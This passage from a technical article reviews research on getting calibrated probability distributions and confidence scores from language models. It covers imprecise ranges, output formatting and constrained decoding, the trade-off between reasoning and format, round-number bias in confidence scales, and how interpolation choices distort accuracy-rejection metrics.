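In this test, even asking for a single confidence lowered accuracy by six points, so the problem is not limited to distributions. Asking for two guesses lowered accuracy the most. On one contest set, the February 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, it fell from 46.1% to 27.1%. One possible cause is reply length, because Li and colleagues cut off replies at 16,384 tokens and included the unfinished ones in the accuracy figures. This would lower the measured accuracy of any prompt that makes the model write more.

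Asking about rivals reduced overconfidence here, unlike on OlympiadBench. But the ECE figures can't be compared with ordinary ones, because Li and colleagues computed them on samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. For these problems, it seems safer to let the model solve the problem first and then ask about confidence in a separate message, which at least can't change the answer.

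### Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

A full distribution still can't express every kind of doubt. Yang, Muandet and colleagues give the example of a question asking which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, with England and Wales among the options. The two hosted it together, so a well-informed model might give each of them 0.5, but so might a model that knows nothing about cricket. The distribution doesn't show whether a model is indifferent between two good answers or ignorant.

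Imprecise probabilities distinguish the two cases by giving each answer a range. The well-informed model might give both countries a range from 0.45 to 0.55, and the ignorant one a range from 0.1 to 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes the long history of this approach.

The prompt asks for a lower and an upper probability for every answer. The lower one is the smallest probability the model finds plausible, and the upper one is the largest it could defend. The lower probabilities may not sum to more than 1, and the upper ones may not sum to less than 1, since otherwise no ordinary distribution would fit inside the ranges. A simple measure of the overall imprecision is

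1 − Σ (lower probabilities)

This comes to 0.1 for the well-informed model and 0.8 for the ignorant one. It is an upper bound on a more exact measure that takes much longer to compute when there are many answers.

To test whether the ranges measure something distinct, Yang, Muandet and colleagues built an artificial task in which they could control both kinds of uncertainty. They gave GPT-5-mini examples of words transformed by a hidden rule and asked it to apply the rule to a new word. The rule replaced each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, then rotated the letters by one position. Each output letter also had some chance of becoming lower case. More examples help a model learn the rule, but no number of examples will help it predict which letters will be lower case.

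With 80 examples, making the lower-case letters more frequent raised the uncertainty implied by a single confidence, while the imprecision of the ranges stayed roughly flat. With the randomness fixed, adding examples reduced both the model's mistakes and the imprecision of the ranges. The single confidence did not improve as accuracy rose, even though the scoring ignored capitalization. At least in this task, the ranges therefore responded to what the model had yet to learn, as intended.

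The benefit was smaller on real questions. The table gives the AUROC for three of the methods. The last two datasets contain only questions with a single correct answer.

| Model and dataset | Single confidence | Four guesses | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.771 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.771 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.786 |
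| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.713 |

For GPT-5, the differences between the three methods are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ranges beat four guesses by two to four points. Each run used only 200 questions per dataset. AUROC doesn't measure whether the bounds are at the right level, so a lower probability of 0.6 doesn't guarantee that the answer is right at least 60% of the time.

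The betting prompt with prices that sum to $1 detected ambiguous questions better than any other method tested, including asking the model directly how likely a question was to be ambiguous. This suggests that the spread of a distribution can reveal information that direct questioning misses. However, the prompt's instruction to consider that several answers may be equally correct fits awkwardly with its pricing rule, because fair prices would sum to more than $1 if bets on both England and Wales paid out.

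Yang, Muandet and colleagues also tried a scale on which the numbers don't have to add up to a fixed total. Each answer gets a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, and at least one answer must get a 1. A model can then rate "None of the above" without lowering its ratings of the other answers. This method ranked behind the ranges overall, and slightly behind four guesses.

### Distributions as a way to get varied answers

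Some users ask for a distribution to get a variety of answers rather than the probabilities. Chat models tend to repeat the same reply even when many would do. Asked five times for a joke about coffee, a model may respond every time with the one about the coffee that got mugged. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking instead for five jokes together with their probabilities.

The paper traces the repetition to the human ratings used in training, which favour familiar text even when replies are equally correct. Training on these ratings concentrates a model's output on its most typical reply. The most typical reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set, closer to the range the model learned before it was trained on the ratings.

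*Verbalized Sampling* reports that the method made creative writing replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, with larger benefits for more capable models, and that it didn't reduce factual accuracy. The probabilities don't need to be well calibrated for creative writing, because a user who wants a fresh joke doesn't need to know the true frequency of each one. Users can still control the output by asking only for replies with a probability below some threshold, which pushes the model towards more unusual ones.

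## Output constraints and room to reason

The model writes its distribution as text, which a program then has to parse into numbers. The last two lines of the staged prompt make parsing easier, but they also stop the model from writing out any reasoning first, which may make the probabilities worse.

### From reply to numbers

The program first finds the dict, which is simple if the reply contains nothing else, and then converts the text into labels and numbers. One missing quotation mark, or an opening such as "Here is the distribution:", will stop a strict parser. A correct reply can also fail if the program expects a different notation. Python accepts single quotation marks around the labels, but JSON, a similar format that most web services use, requires double ones.

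A dict can load correctly and still be unusable, for example because it leaves out "surprise" or contains "sad" where the list has "sadness". The program can correct obvious misspellings. Treating a missing label as a zero is riskier, because the NLL becomes infinite if that label is the true one.

The last check is that the numbers sum to 1. It needs some tolerance, because computers store most decimals inexactly. If a program adds the six probabilities for the self-pitying message one after another in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, it gets 1.0000000000000002.

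How often replies can't be parsed depends on the task as well as the model. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, asked several models for answers in JSON. Claude 3 Haiku's replies were unreadable 60% of the time on school mathematics but only 0.1% of the time on medical diagnosis. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never failed on either. Asking Claude 3 Haiku to fix the format of broken replies raised the scores. If the replies contain probabilities, such a repair carries a small risk of changing a number as well as the punctuation.

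A wrong total is easier to fix, because the program can divide every number by the total. This is common practice and leaves the order of the labels unchanged. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, for example, rescales distributions with wrong totals and discards invalid replies. Rescaling should come before scoring, because otherwise a model that gave every emotion a probability of 1 would get a perfect NLL of 0 on every message.

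Dividing each probability by the total works best when the total is already close to 1 and every label is present. With an open list of answers, a total below 1 may be correct, so the method in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* divides only when the total exceeds 1. Division also lowered AUROC in tests by Wang, Ma and Liu, especially on free-text questions.

### How often the numbers add up

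Wang and colleagues report in a table how many of their distributions summed to 1 and how many test replies they kept after resending failed prompts.

| Dataset | Sum of 1, both Claude models | Sum of 1, Mixtral | Kept, Claude 2 | Kept, Claude 3 Sonnet | Kept, Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (2 labels) | Over 95% | 75.5% | 24,998 | 24,988 | 24,999 |
| Emotion (6 labels) | Over 95% | 73.8% | 1,993 | 2,000 | 1,984 |
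| Amazon Massive (60 labels) | Lower | 57.8% | 2,967 | 2,973 | 2,932 |

The Claude models nearly always produced a proper distribution over two or six labels, but less often over 60. Raising the sampling temperature tended to make proper distributions less common on Amazon Massive, particularly for Claude 2. Wang and colleagues suggest that long label names, such as "cooking_query", create more chances for error when tokens are sampled more randomly.

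Mixtral had trouble making its probabilities sum to 1 even with two labels, although its totals on IMDB averaged close to 1 and varied little. On Amazon Massive, 42% of its distributions had the wrong total, yet nearly all its replies appear in the results. Wang and colleagues evidently kept distributions with wrong totals and dropped only replies they could not read. Mixtral's poor calibration before rescaling may therefore be partly due to arithmetic errors.

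Newer models do much better on short lists of labels. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for probabilities over three or four categories, with reasoning switched off. They accepted a reply only if it had the expected fields, every number was between 0 and 1, and the total was within one millionth of 1. They did not repair invalid replies or resend the requests.

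Requiring a valid reply from all three models removed 6 of 3,581 news sentences, 26 of 3,000 online comments and 37 of 4,308 protest reports, less than 1% of each dataset. Qwen3-32B caused all 26 failures on the comments and four of the six on the news sentences, and Claude Sonnet 5 caused the other two. These figures don't show how current models would handle 60 labels, where older models had the most difficulty.

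### Retries and dropped cases

Resending a prompt, as Wang and colleagues did, helps when a failure is partly random, such as a stray sentence before the dict. But a model that refuses to judge a text may well refuse again.

Leaving out the replies that still fail can make a result look better than it should, because the texts that cause them may be harder than average, as they seem to have been in Wang and colleagues' study. For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues also scored the three models on only the texts for which all three had given a usable reply. On Amazon Massive, this removed 44 of Claude 3 Sonnet's texts, mostly because Mixtral had failed on them. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 79.2% to 79.7%, so it had labelled only about 20 of those 44 texts correctly.

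A stricter method counts every unusable reply as an error:

accuracy on all texts = accuracy on kept texts × share of texts kept

Counting dropped texts as wrong lowers Mixtral's accuracy on Amazon Massive from 68.9% to about 68%. The correction is small because Wang and colleagues dropped few texts. A system that dropped one text in ten and got 80% of the rest right would be right on only 72% of all texts.

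A failure rate means little without the number of attempts allowed, because a company that resends each failed prompt up to five times will get more usable replies than one that sends each prompt only once.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

All these failures arise because the prompt only asks for a format. Software can also enforce one while the model generates its reply, a technique called constrained decoding. Before the model picks each token, the software works out which tokens could come next in a valid reply. It sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

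p′(token) = p(token) / Z, if the token is allowed, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the model would open its reply with "{" 60% of the time, "Here" 30% and "I" 10%. If the format requires an opening brace, Z is 0.6 and the brace's probability rises to 1. It would also rise to 1 if the brace had started at 1% and the model had been about to write "I can't judge this person's feelings". The user would then get a set of numbers instead of a refusal, and couldn't tell that the model would have declined.

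Commercial services offer output constraints at two levels. A JSON mode guarantees valid JSON with any content. A schema also fixes each field's name and type.

| Property of the reply | Request in the prompt | JSON mode | Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable by a program | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly the six expected labels | Usually | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Every value a number from 0 to 1 | Usually | Not guaranteed | Yes, if the software supports ranges |
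| Values that sum to 1 | Varies by model | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Sensible probabilities | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A schema can't ensure that the probabilities add up to the required total, because it describes each field separately and the total depends on all of them. Special software could track the remaining probability and assign it to the last label. The total would then be right, but the last number would come from subtraction and might differ from the probability the model would otherwise have given that label.

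The guarantees in the table have limits, since a reply that reaches its maximum length before the closing brace is still unreadable. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open models with four formats, including JSON. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve accuracy, which was 57.3% without enforcement and 55.7% with it. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes "wrong answer, valid schema" as the dangerous outcome, because no error message warns the user.

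Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-nano, when forced to respond in XML, filled the answer field of a mathematics problem with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Its accuracy was 29.5%, against 86.7% for the older GPT-5-nano with the same prompt and enforcement. Its accuracy did not collapse under enforced JSON, probably because OpenAI had trained it mainly on JSON.

### Does enforcement distort the answer?

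Enforcement looks only one token ahead, so it can change the relative probabilities of the permitted answers. Suppose a schema allows only "joy" or "sadness". Without the schema, the model would write "joy" 50% of the time, "serenity" 45% and "sadness" 5%. If enforcement preserved the relative probabilities of the two permitted labels, "sadness" would appear in 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%, of replies.

Now suppose "serenity" and "sadness" both begin with the token "s". The software allows "s" because "sadness" is still possible, and the model picks "s" half the time. The software then blocks "erenity", so all of those replies become "sadness", and that label's share rises to 50%.

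Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this distortion can't make the correct answer less likely, as long as the format permits that answer and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. The probability of an answer under enforcement is

P′(answer) = P(answer) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

with one Z for each token of the answer. No Z exceeds 1, so P′ is at least as large as P. In the example, "sadness" goes from 0.05 to 0.05 / (1 × 0.1) = 0.5, and "joy" stays at 0.5.

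The proof applies to answers with one correct form, such as a label or a number. A stated distribution has no single correct form, so the proof doesn't show that its probabilities are as well calibrated under enforcement as without it. The condition about earlier reasoning also matters, because accuracy can fall if the format changes how the model reasons or leaves no room for it to reason.

### The dispute over format and reasoning

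Tam and colleagues started the debate in 2024 when they found that strict formats made models reason worse. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the prompt asked for free text, JSON in general, or JSON with particular fields. The software did not enforce any of these formats.

| Model | Free text | JSON, any fields | JSON, specified fields |
|---|---|---|---|
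| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Some of these losses may have little to do with reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell by 63 points on the task where 60% of its JSON replies were unreadable. Tam and colleagues argue that unreadable replies were not the main cause overall, and Llama 3 8B's results support this. It scored 38 points lower in JSON on a word puzzle about joining the last letters of several names, although only 0.15% of its replies were unreadable.

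GPT-3.5 Turbo's results on the same puzzle have a simpler explanation. In JSON mode, all its replies put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model wrote its reasoning too late to help with the answer.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, the software company dottxt replied in 2024 that the comparison was unfair. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a later causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, and argues that format matters mainly on tasks that strain a model's abilities.

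Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open models the same prompt with and without enforcement, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss, 36 already had it without enforcement.

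The formatted replies also tended to be shorter, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Answers went from right to wrong most often where the length changed most, so models probably lost accuracy because they wrote out less of their reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with ten open models. When the prompt and format were the same, enforcing the format matched or improved accuracy. Enforcement helped most when the schema also ruled out impossible answers, for example by requiring a whole number from 0 to 999. The equivalent schema for a stated distribution would require a value between 0 and 1 for every label.

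Some newer commercial models lose little or no accuracy when asked for a particular format. When Lee and colleagues requested a format without enforcing it, average accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points each for Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. It fell by 5.2 points for the older GPT-5-nano.

The staged prompt is stricter than the formats in these experiments, which included a field for reasoning. Its "no other words" clause prevents reasoning unless the model can reason before its visible reply. The harm to performance should therefore depend on how much the task needs reasoning, and may be small for sorting short messages. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode often matched or beat free text on classification, and they suggest that limiting the possible answers prevented some mistakes.

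### Reasoning before the number

Reasoning could also improve the stated probabilities without changing the label, by having the model write down its doubts before it writes a number. Tian and colleagues tested this on gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023. They had the model reason before its guess, in one reply or two, or between the guess and the probability. None of these versions consistently improved calibration. The main version, at least, asked for only one sentence of reasoning, and the questions tested factual recall, where reasoning helps less than in mathematics.

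Models trained to reason at length give different results. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with ordinary models built on the same base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Every model got the same instructions to answer the question, assess its confidence and then choose one of ten classes from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The table shows three pairs on two sets of factual questions, with the ordinary model first in each cell.

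| Pair | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129, 0.042 | 0.769, 0.782 | 0.297, 0.195 | 0.720, 0.749 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 0.084, 0.029 | 0.675, 0.777 | 0.246, 0.209 | 0.643, 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | 0.130, 0.104 | 0.749, 0.763 | 0.302, 0.288 | 0.721, 0.743 |

Better answers don't explain these gains. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was right 57% of the time and GLM-4 64%, but GLM-Z1 was still better calibrated.

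Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Fewer than 36 of these comparisons may be independent, because the main results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical to three decimals on every dataset, which suggests a copying error.

To see when the improvement happens, the researchers cut the reasoning off at 11 points, from the start to the end, and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. The reasoning models' confidence generally became more accurate as the reasoning went on, but the ordinary models' confidence showed no such trend. On NonambigQA, the ordinary models' Brier scores were best with no reasoning. This fits Tian and colleagues' result.

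Yoon and colleagues then edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen to find out which parts mattered for calibration. On TriviaQA, the model's ECE was 0.042 with the full reasoning and 0.150 with none. ECE rose to 0.063 when they removed only the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence, and to 0.161 when they removed the alternatives it had considered and the steps it had retraced. A prompt that invites the model to consider rival answers is therefore likely to help more than one that tells it to think about its confidence.

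Ordinary models can learn this style of reasoning from examples. Three samples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning reduced GLM-4's ECE from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA.

These findings apply less well to a dict of decimals, because reasoning and non-reasoning models both became worse calibrated on average when the researchers asked for a plain number instead of one of the ten classes. With plain numbers, GLM-Z1's ECE on NonambigQA was higher than GLM-4's (0.306 against 0.217). The reasoning model in every pair still had the higher AUROC, so its numbers better separated right answers from wrong ones, even when they were too high or too low overall.

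Long reasoning can also make a model overconfident, as Qwen3.8-27B was in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. However, they measured its confidence from token probabilities. After a long argument for one answer, the next token is nearly certain, whereas a written number can still reflect doubts raised during the reasoning.

### Quoting the evidence

For classification, quoting a few words from the text may give a model enough room to reason. In *Improving Large Language Model Confidence Estimates using Extractive Rationales for Classification*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) asked models to sort 3,000 tweets about disasters into five categories and quote the words that supported each label. The models gave the quotation either before or after the label, and their confidence either in the same reply or in a second message. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

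| Model and arrangement | No quotation | Quotation, then label | Label, then quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, one reply | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| GPT-4o mini, two messages | 0.069 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one reply | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two messages | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.046 |

Quoting reduced the error in every case and left accuracy about the same or slightly higher. Neither position was consistently better.

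The quotation's content also mattered. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini's quotations with unrelated phrases from the tweet before asking for its confidence, its ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.074 when the quotation came first and from 0.039 to 0.059 when the label came first.

The study covers only one task, leaves out two categories for which the models tended to quote the whole tweet, and doesn't test free-form reasoning. Still, it is the closest evidence for the kind of sorting the staged prompt does, and it suggests that requiring "no other words" gives up an easy improvement.

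### A format with room for both

A prompt can allow reasoning and still end in something a program can read. For the emotion dataset, it might run as follows:

> Decide which of these emotions the message expresses: sadness, joy, love, anger, fear, surprise. Quote the words that support the likeliest emotion, and consider at least one alternative. Name your choice and the probability that it is right. Then, on the last line, write only a JSON object with a probability for each emotion. The probabilities must sum to 1.

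The program reads only the last line, so only that line has to be restricted to probabilities. Before it, the model writes out the label and the confidence, which could either improve the distribution or anchor it. No published study has tested this combination.

Users can enforce the format of the final line without constraining the reasoning. With an open model, the software can wait to apply the schema until the model has finished reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues found that this added fewer than 15 tokens. With a commercial service, the user can send one request for an unconstrained answer and a second to put that answer into the schema. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this significantly improved accuracy over a single formatted reply in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens.

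The third option is to use a model that reasons before its visible reply and apply the schema only to the reply. Results improved in 43 of the 72 comparisons and worsened in 11. If everything must fit in one JSON object, the reasoning field should come first, and the user should check that the model fills it in first.

The program should then check the labels, the range of each number and the total. It can rescale the numbers if their total is slightly off, and resend the prompt once if a label is missing or the last line is unreadable. Any text that still fails can go to a person, and should count as a failure when the company measures how well the system works.

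## The numeric scale

A distribution can have the right labels and total but still use very few different numbers. Language models that can choose any whole number from 0 to 100 mostly write a few round ones, such as 90, 95 and 100. Many answers then get the same score, so a user who wants to check only the doubtful ones can't pick them out.

### A preference for round numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) measured how strong this habit is. They gave six models 1,000 questions from MMLU, the GSM8K mathematics problems and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Each model answered and then rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The table shows averages over the three datasets.

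| Model | Commonest value | Share of replies | Accuracy at that value | Share of three commonest values | Distinct values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
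| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |

Every model was 10 to 29 percentage points less accurate than the confidence score it gave most often implied. Dai and Wang conclude that models give this score by default, largely regardless of the question.

Models probably favor round numbers because they learn from human writing, and people favor them too. Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025) suggest this explanation in *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, after finding that three models mostly ended their probabilities with a 0 or a 5, whatever the task. Token probabilities fit this explanation. When Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B were about to write a confidence, multiples of five held 92% and 94% of the probability, although they make up only 21 of the 101 permitted numbers. More random sampling therefore changes little. At a sampling temperature of 1, GPT-5.2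 still wrote a multiple of five 88% of the time.

### What tied scores cost

Suppose a company has 100 answers from a model and wants to pass the least certain ones to its staff. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 60 | 54 |
| 90 | 30 | 21 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 |

If the company accepts every answer, 80% are right. If it accepts only answers at 90 or above, it sends 10 to the staff, and 75 of the remaining 90 (83.3%) are right. If it accepts only those at 95, it sends 40 to the staff, and 90% of the rest are right. If the staff have time for 25 answers, no threshold sends them exactly that many. If the company needs an accuracy of 85%, it has to send all 40.

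The same thing happens with real data. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label the 872 film-review sentences in the SST-2 test set as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values, from 60% to 98%, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and left 98.7%, so a user who needed 98% accuracy would have to reject 39.7% of the answers.

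Each threshold gives a classifier an operating point, a balance between the mistakes it makes and the cases it catches. Beyazit and colleagues counted the operating points available on 11 pooled datasets, each with two possible labels. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote 16 distinct probabilities, Amazon's Nova Pro wrote 23, and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output wrote 21. The Qwen model's token probabilities took 41,671 distinct values.

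They also measured how finely a user could adjust recall, the share of true cases that the system finds. A fraud detector with a recall of 0.8, for example, flags 80% of fraudulent payments. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal cells and looked for the smallest cell size at which every cell contained an operating point. That size was 0.45 for Claude 3 Sonnet's written probabilities and 0.028 for Qwen's token probabilities. A bank that used Claude's numbers might therefore have no setting near the recall it wanted.

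### Curves that reward ties

Ties can also distort comparisons between ways of estimating confidence. These comparisons often use the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. A good method rejects wrong answers first, so its curve rises quickly. The area under the curve (AUARC) summarizes this in one number, and higher is better.

With few distinct scores, the curve is only a few points, and the researcher has to decide what lies between them. Stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy flat until the next real threshold. Linear interpolation draws a straight line from one point to the next. In the invented example, the areas are

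stepwise: 0.1 × 0.800 + 0.3 × 0.833 + 0.6 × 0.900 = 0.87

linear: 0.1 × 0.817 + 0.3 × 0.867 + 0.6 × 0.950 = 0.91

Most of the difference comes from the last 60 answers. By convention, accuracy is 100% when a system rejects everything, so the straight line climbs from 90% to 100% as the company rejects them. But those answers all have a confidence of 95, so the company has no way to reject the wrong ones first.

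Merdjanovska and colleagues found that this choice can reverse a ranking. They tested Qwen3-32B on SST-2 and on three datasets covering five-level sentiment, question topics and how well products matched a search.

| Method | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise | Share of five commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of four replies that agree | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) | 92% |
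| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) | 93% |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) | 45% |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) | 0% |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, counting how many of four replies agree fell from first to last of four methods. This method can produce only a few different scores, so when all four replies usually agree, most answers tie at the top, where the straight line inflates the result most. Token probabilities almost never tie, so their score stayed the same.

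Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation. They report that several earlier studies used linear interpolation, often because it is the default in a standard software function. The stepwise curve slightly understates the accuracy available to a user who is willing to break ties at random. In the example, the company could send the staff the 10 answers at 80 and a random 15 of the 30 at 90. It could then expect to be right on 86% of the rest, compared with 83.3% on the stepwise curve and 86.7% on the straight line. Over the whole curve, random tie-breaking gives an area of 0.88, which is much closer to the stepwise figure than to the linear one.

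### Changing the range

Dai and Wang also tested whether a different scale would get better numbers out of the models. Their main measure, meta-d′, comes from psychology. It splits a model's answers into those with high and low confidence, and asks how much more often the right answers fall into the high group:

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

H is the share of right answers that have high confidence, and F is the same share for wrong answers. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones have high confidence, meta-d′ is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. If the two shares are equal, meta-d′ is zero, because confidence then doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. To allow for the difficulty of the task, Dai and Wang divide meta-d′ by a related measure, d′, and call the result metacognitive efficiency.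 An efficiency of 1 means that confidence captures all the available information.

The table gives the efficiency for five scales, with a small seventh model, Llama 3 8B, included in the average.

| Scale | Efficiency, average of seven models | Efficiency, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
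| 0–100 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

All seven models had higher efficiency on the 0–20 scale than on 0–100, and their accuracy on the questions hardly changed. The advantage was the same size at higher sampling temperatures in the two models tested. For GPT-5.2, it also persisted when the prompt defined the low end of the scale as certainty. In questionnaire research, by contrast, people do best with five to seven categories.

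The size of the benefit is less certain than it appears in the table, because the cutoff between high and low confidence affects each scale differently. Dai and Wang converted every confidence to a number from 0 to 1 and used a cutoff of 0.9 or 0.95. Ten whole numbers lie above 0.9 on the 0–100 scale, but only 19 and 20 do on 0–20, and only 10 does on 0–10. With that cutoff, a model that usually writes 95 out of 100 counts as highly confident, while one that usually writes 9 out of 10 doesn't. AUROC doesn't require a cutoff, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale.

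The improvement in ECE also depends heavily on how the answers are binned. On MMLU, moving to the 0–20 scale cut GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 with equal-width bins, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that each held the same number of answers. Llama 4 Maverick's ECE fell from 0.115 to 0.082 with equal-width bins and from 0.078 to 0.075 with equal-count bins.

Other experiments have found little effect from the scale. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini about 14,000 factual questions from PopQA and compared four formats, including 0–20 because of its reported advantage. The ECE was 0.41 for 0–20, 0–100 and percentages, and 0.38 for decimals from 0 to 1. The Brier scores ranged only from 0.34 to 0.36. They used an older model and didn't measure meta-d′, so this is not a direct replication. Merdjanovska and colleagues tried a 0–9 scale and found almost the same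 stepwise AUARC as with 0–100, both for Qwen3-32B (0.716 against 0.713) and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.773 against 0.771). A 0–20 scale is easy to try, but it is worth testing on one's own data before expecting a gain.

A more radical option is to estimate confidence from the model's activations with a linear probe, instead of asking for a number. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, using models that grade other models' answers. They varied the score range when setting up the stated-confidence baseline. When Llama 70B judged which answers were correct, the ECE was 0.131 for stated confidence and 0.025 for the probe. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark, stated confidence did better (0.045 against 0.067). Probes also need access to the model's activations, which commercial services don't offer.

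Unfamiliar ranges made the numbers worse. Dai and Wang kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom, telling the model each time that the lowest number meant no confidence at all. A scale from 20 to 100 made little difference. On a scale from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.62 to 0.43. The models kept to numbers near the top and didn't spread out over the new range. Part of the fall may again come from the dividing line, because a confidence of 95 on this scale converts to

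(95 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.875

which is below 0.9. A model that went on writing 95 out of habit would have moved from high confidence to low.

Unusual limits on the scale weakened the preference for round numbers but didn't remove it. On scales such as 0–73 and 14–86, GPT-5.2 wrote multiples of five 72% to 77% of the time, down from 94%, and its efficiency fell to about 0.85. On a scale from 3 to 38, it still wrote them 58% of the time, although only 7 of the 36 allowed numbers are multiples of five. On that scale, 8.6% of GPT-5.2's replies and 21.2% of Qwen3-30B's were well outside the range. Even a scale from 0 to 97 lowered every model's efficiency by 0.02.

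### Recovering finer scores

A user who can see token probabilities can get finer scores from the ordinary 0–100 scale. When a model writes 95, it may also have given some probability to starting with an 8. Merdjanovska and colleagues average over the digits the model might have written:

confidence = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d)

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The tens digit contributes an average of 87 and the units digit an average of 4, so the confidence is 91. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* uses a similar average for one digit, but two digits require an approximation. The service returns probabilities for the units digit only after the tens digit that the model actually wrote. If the model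 wrote 9, those probabilities might be different after an 8. The error is usually small because the tens digit affects the confidence most.

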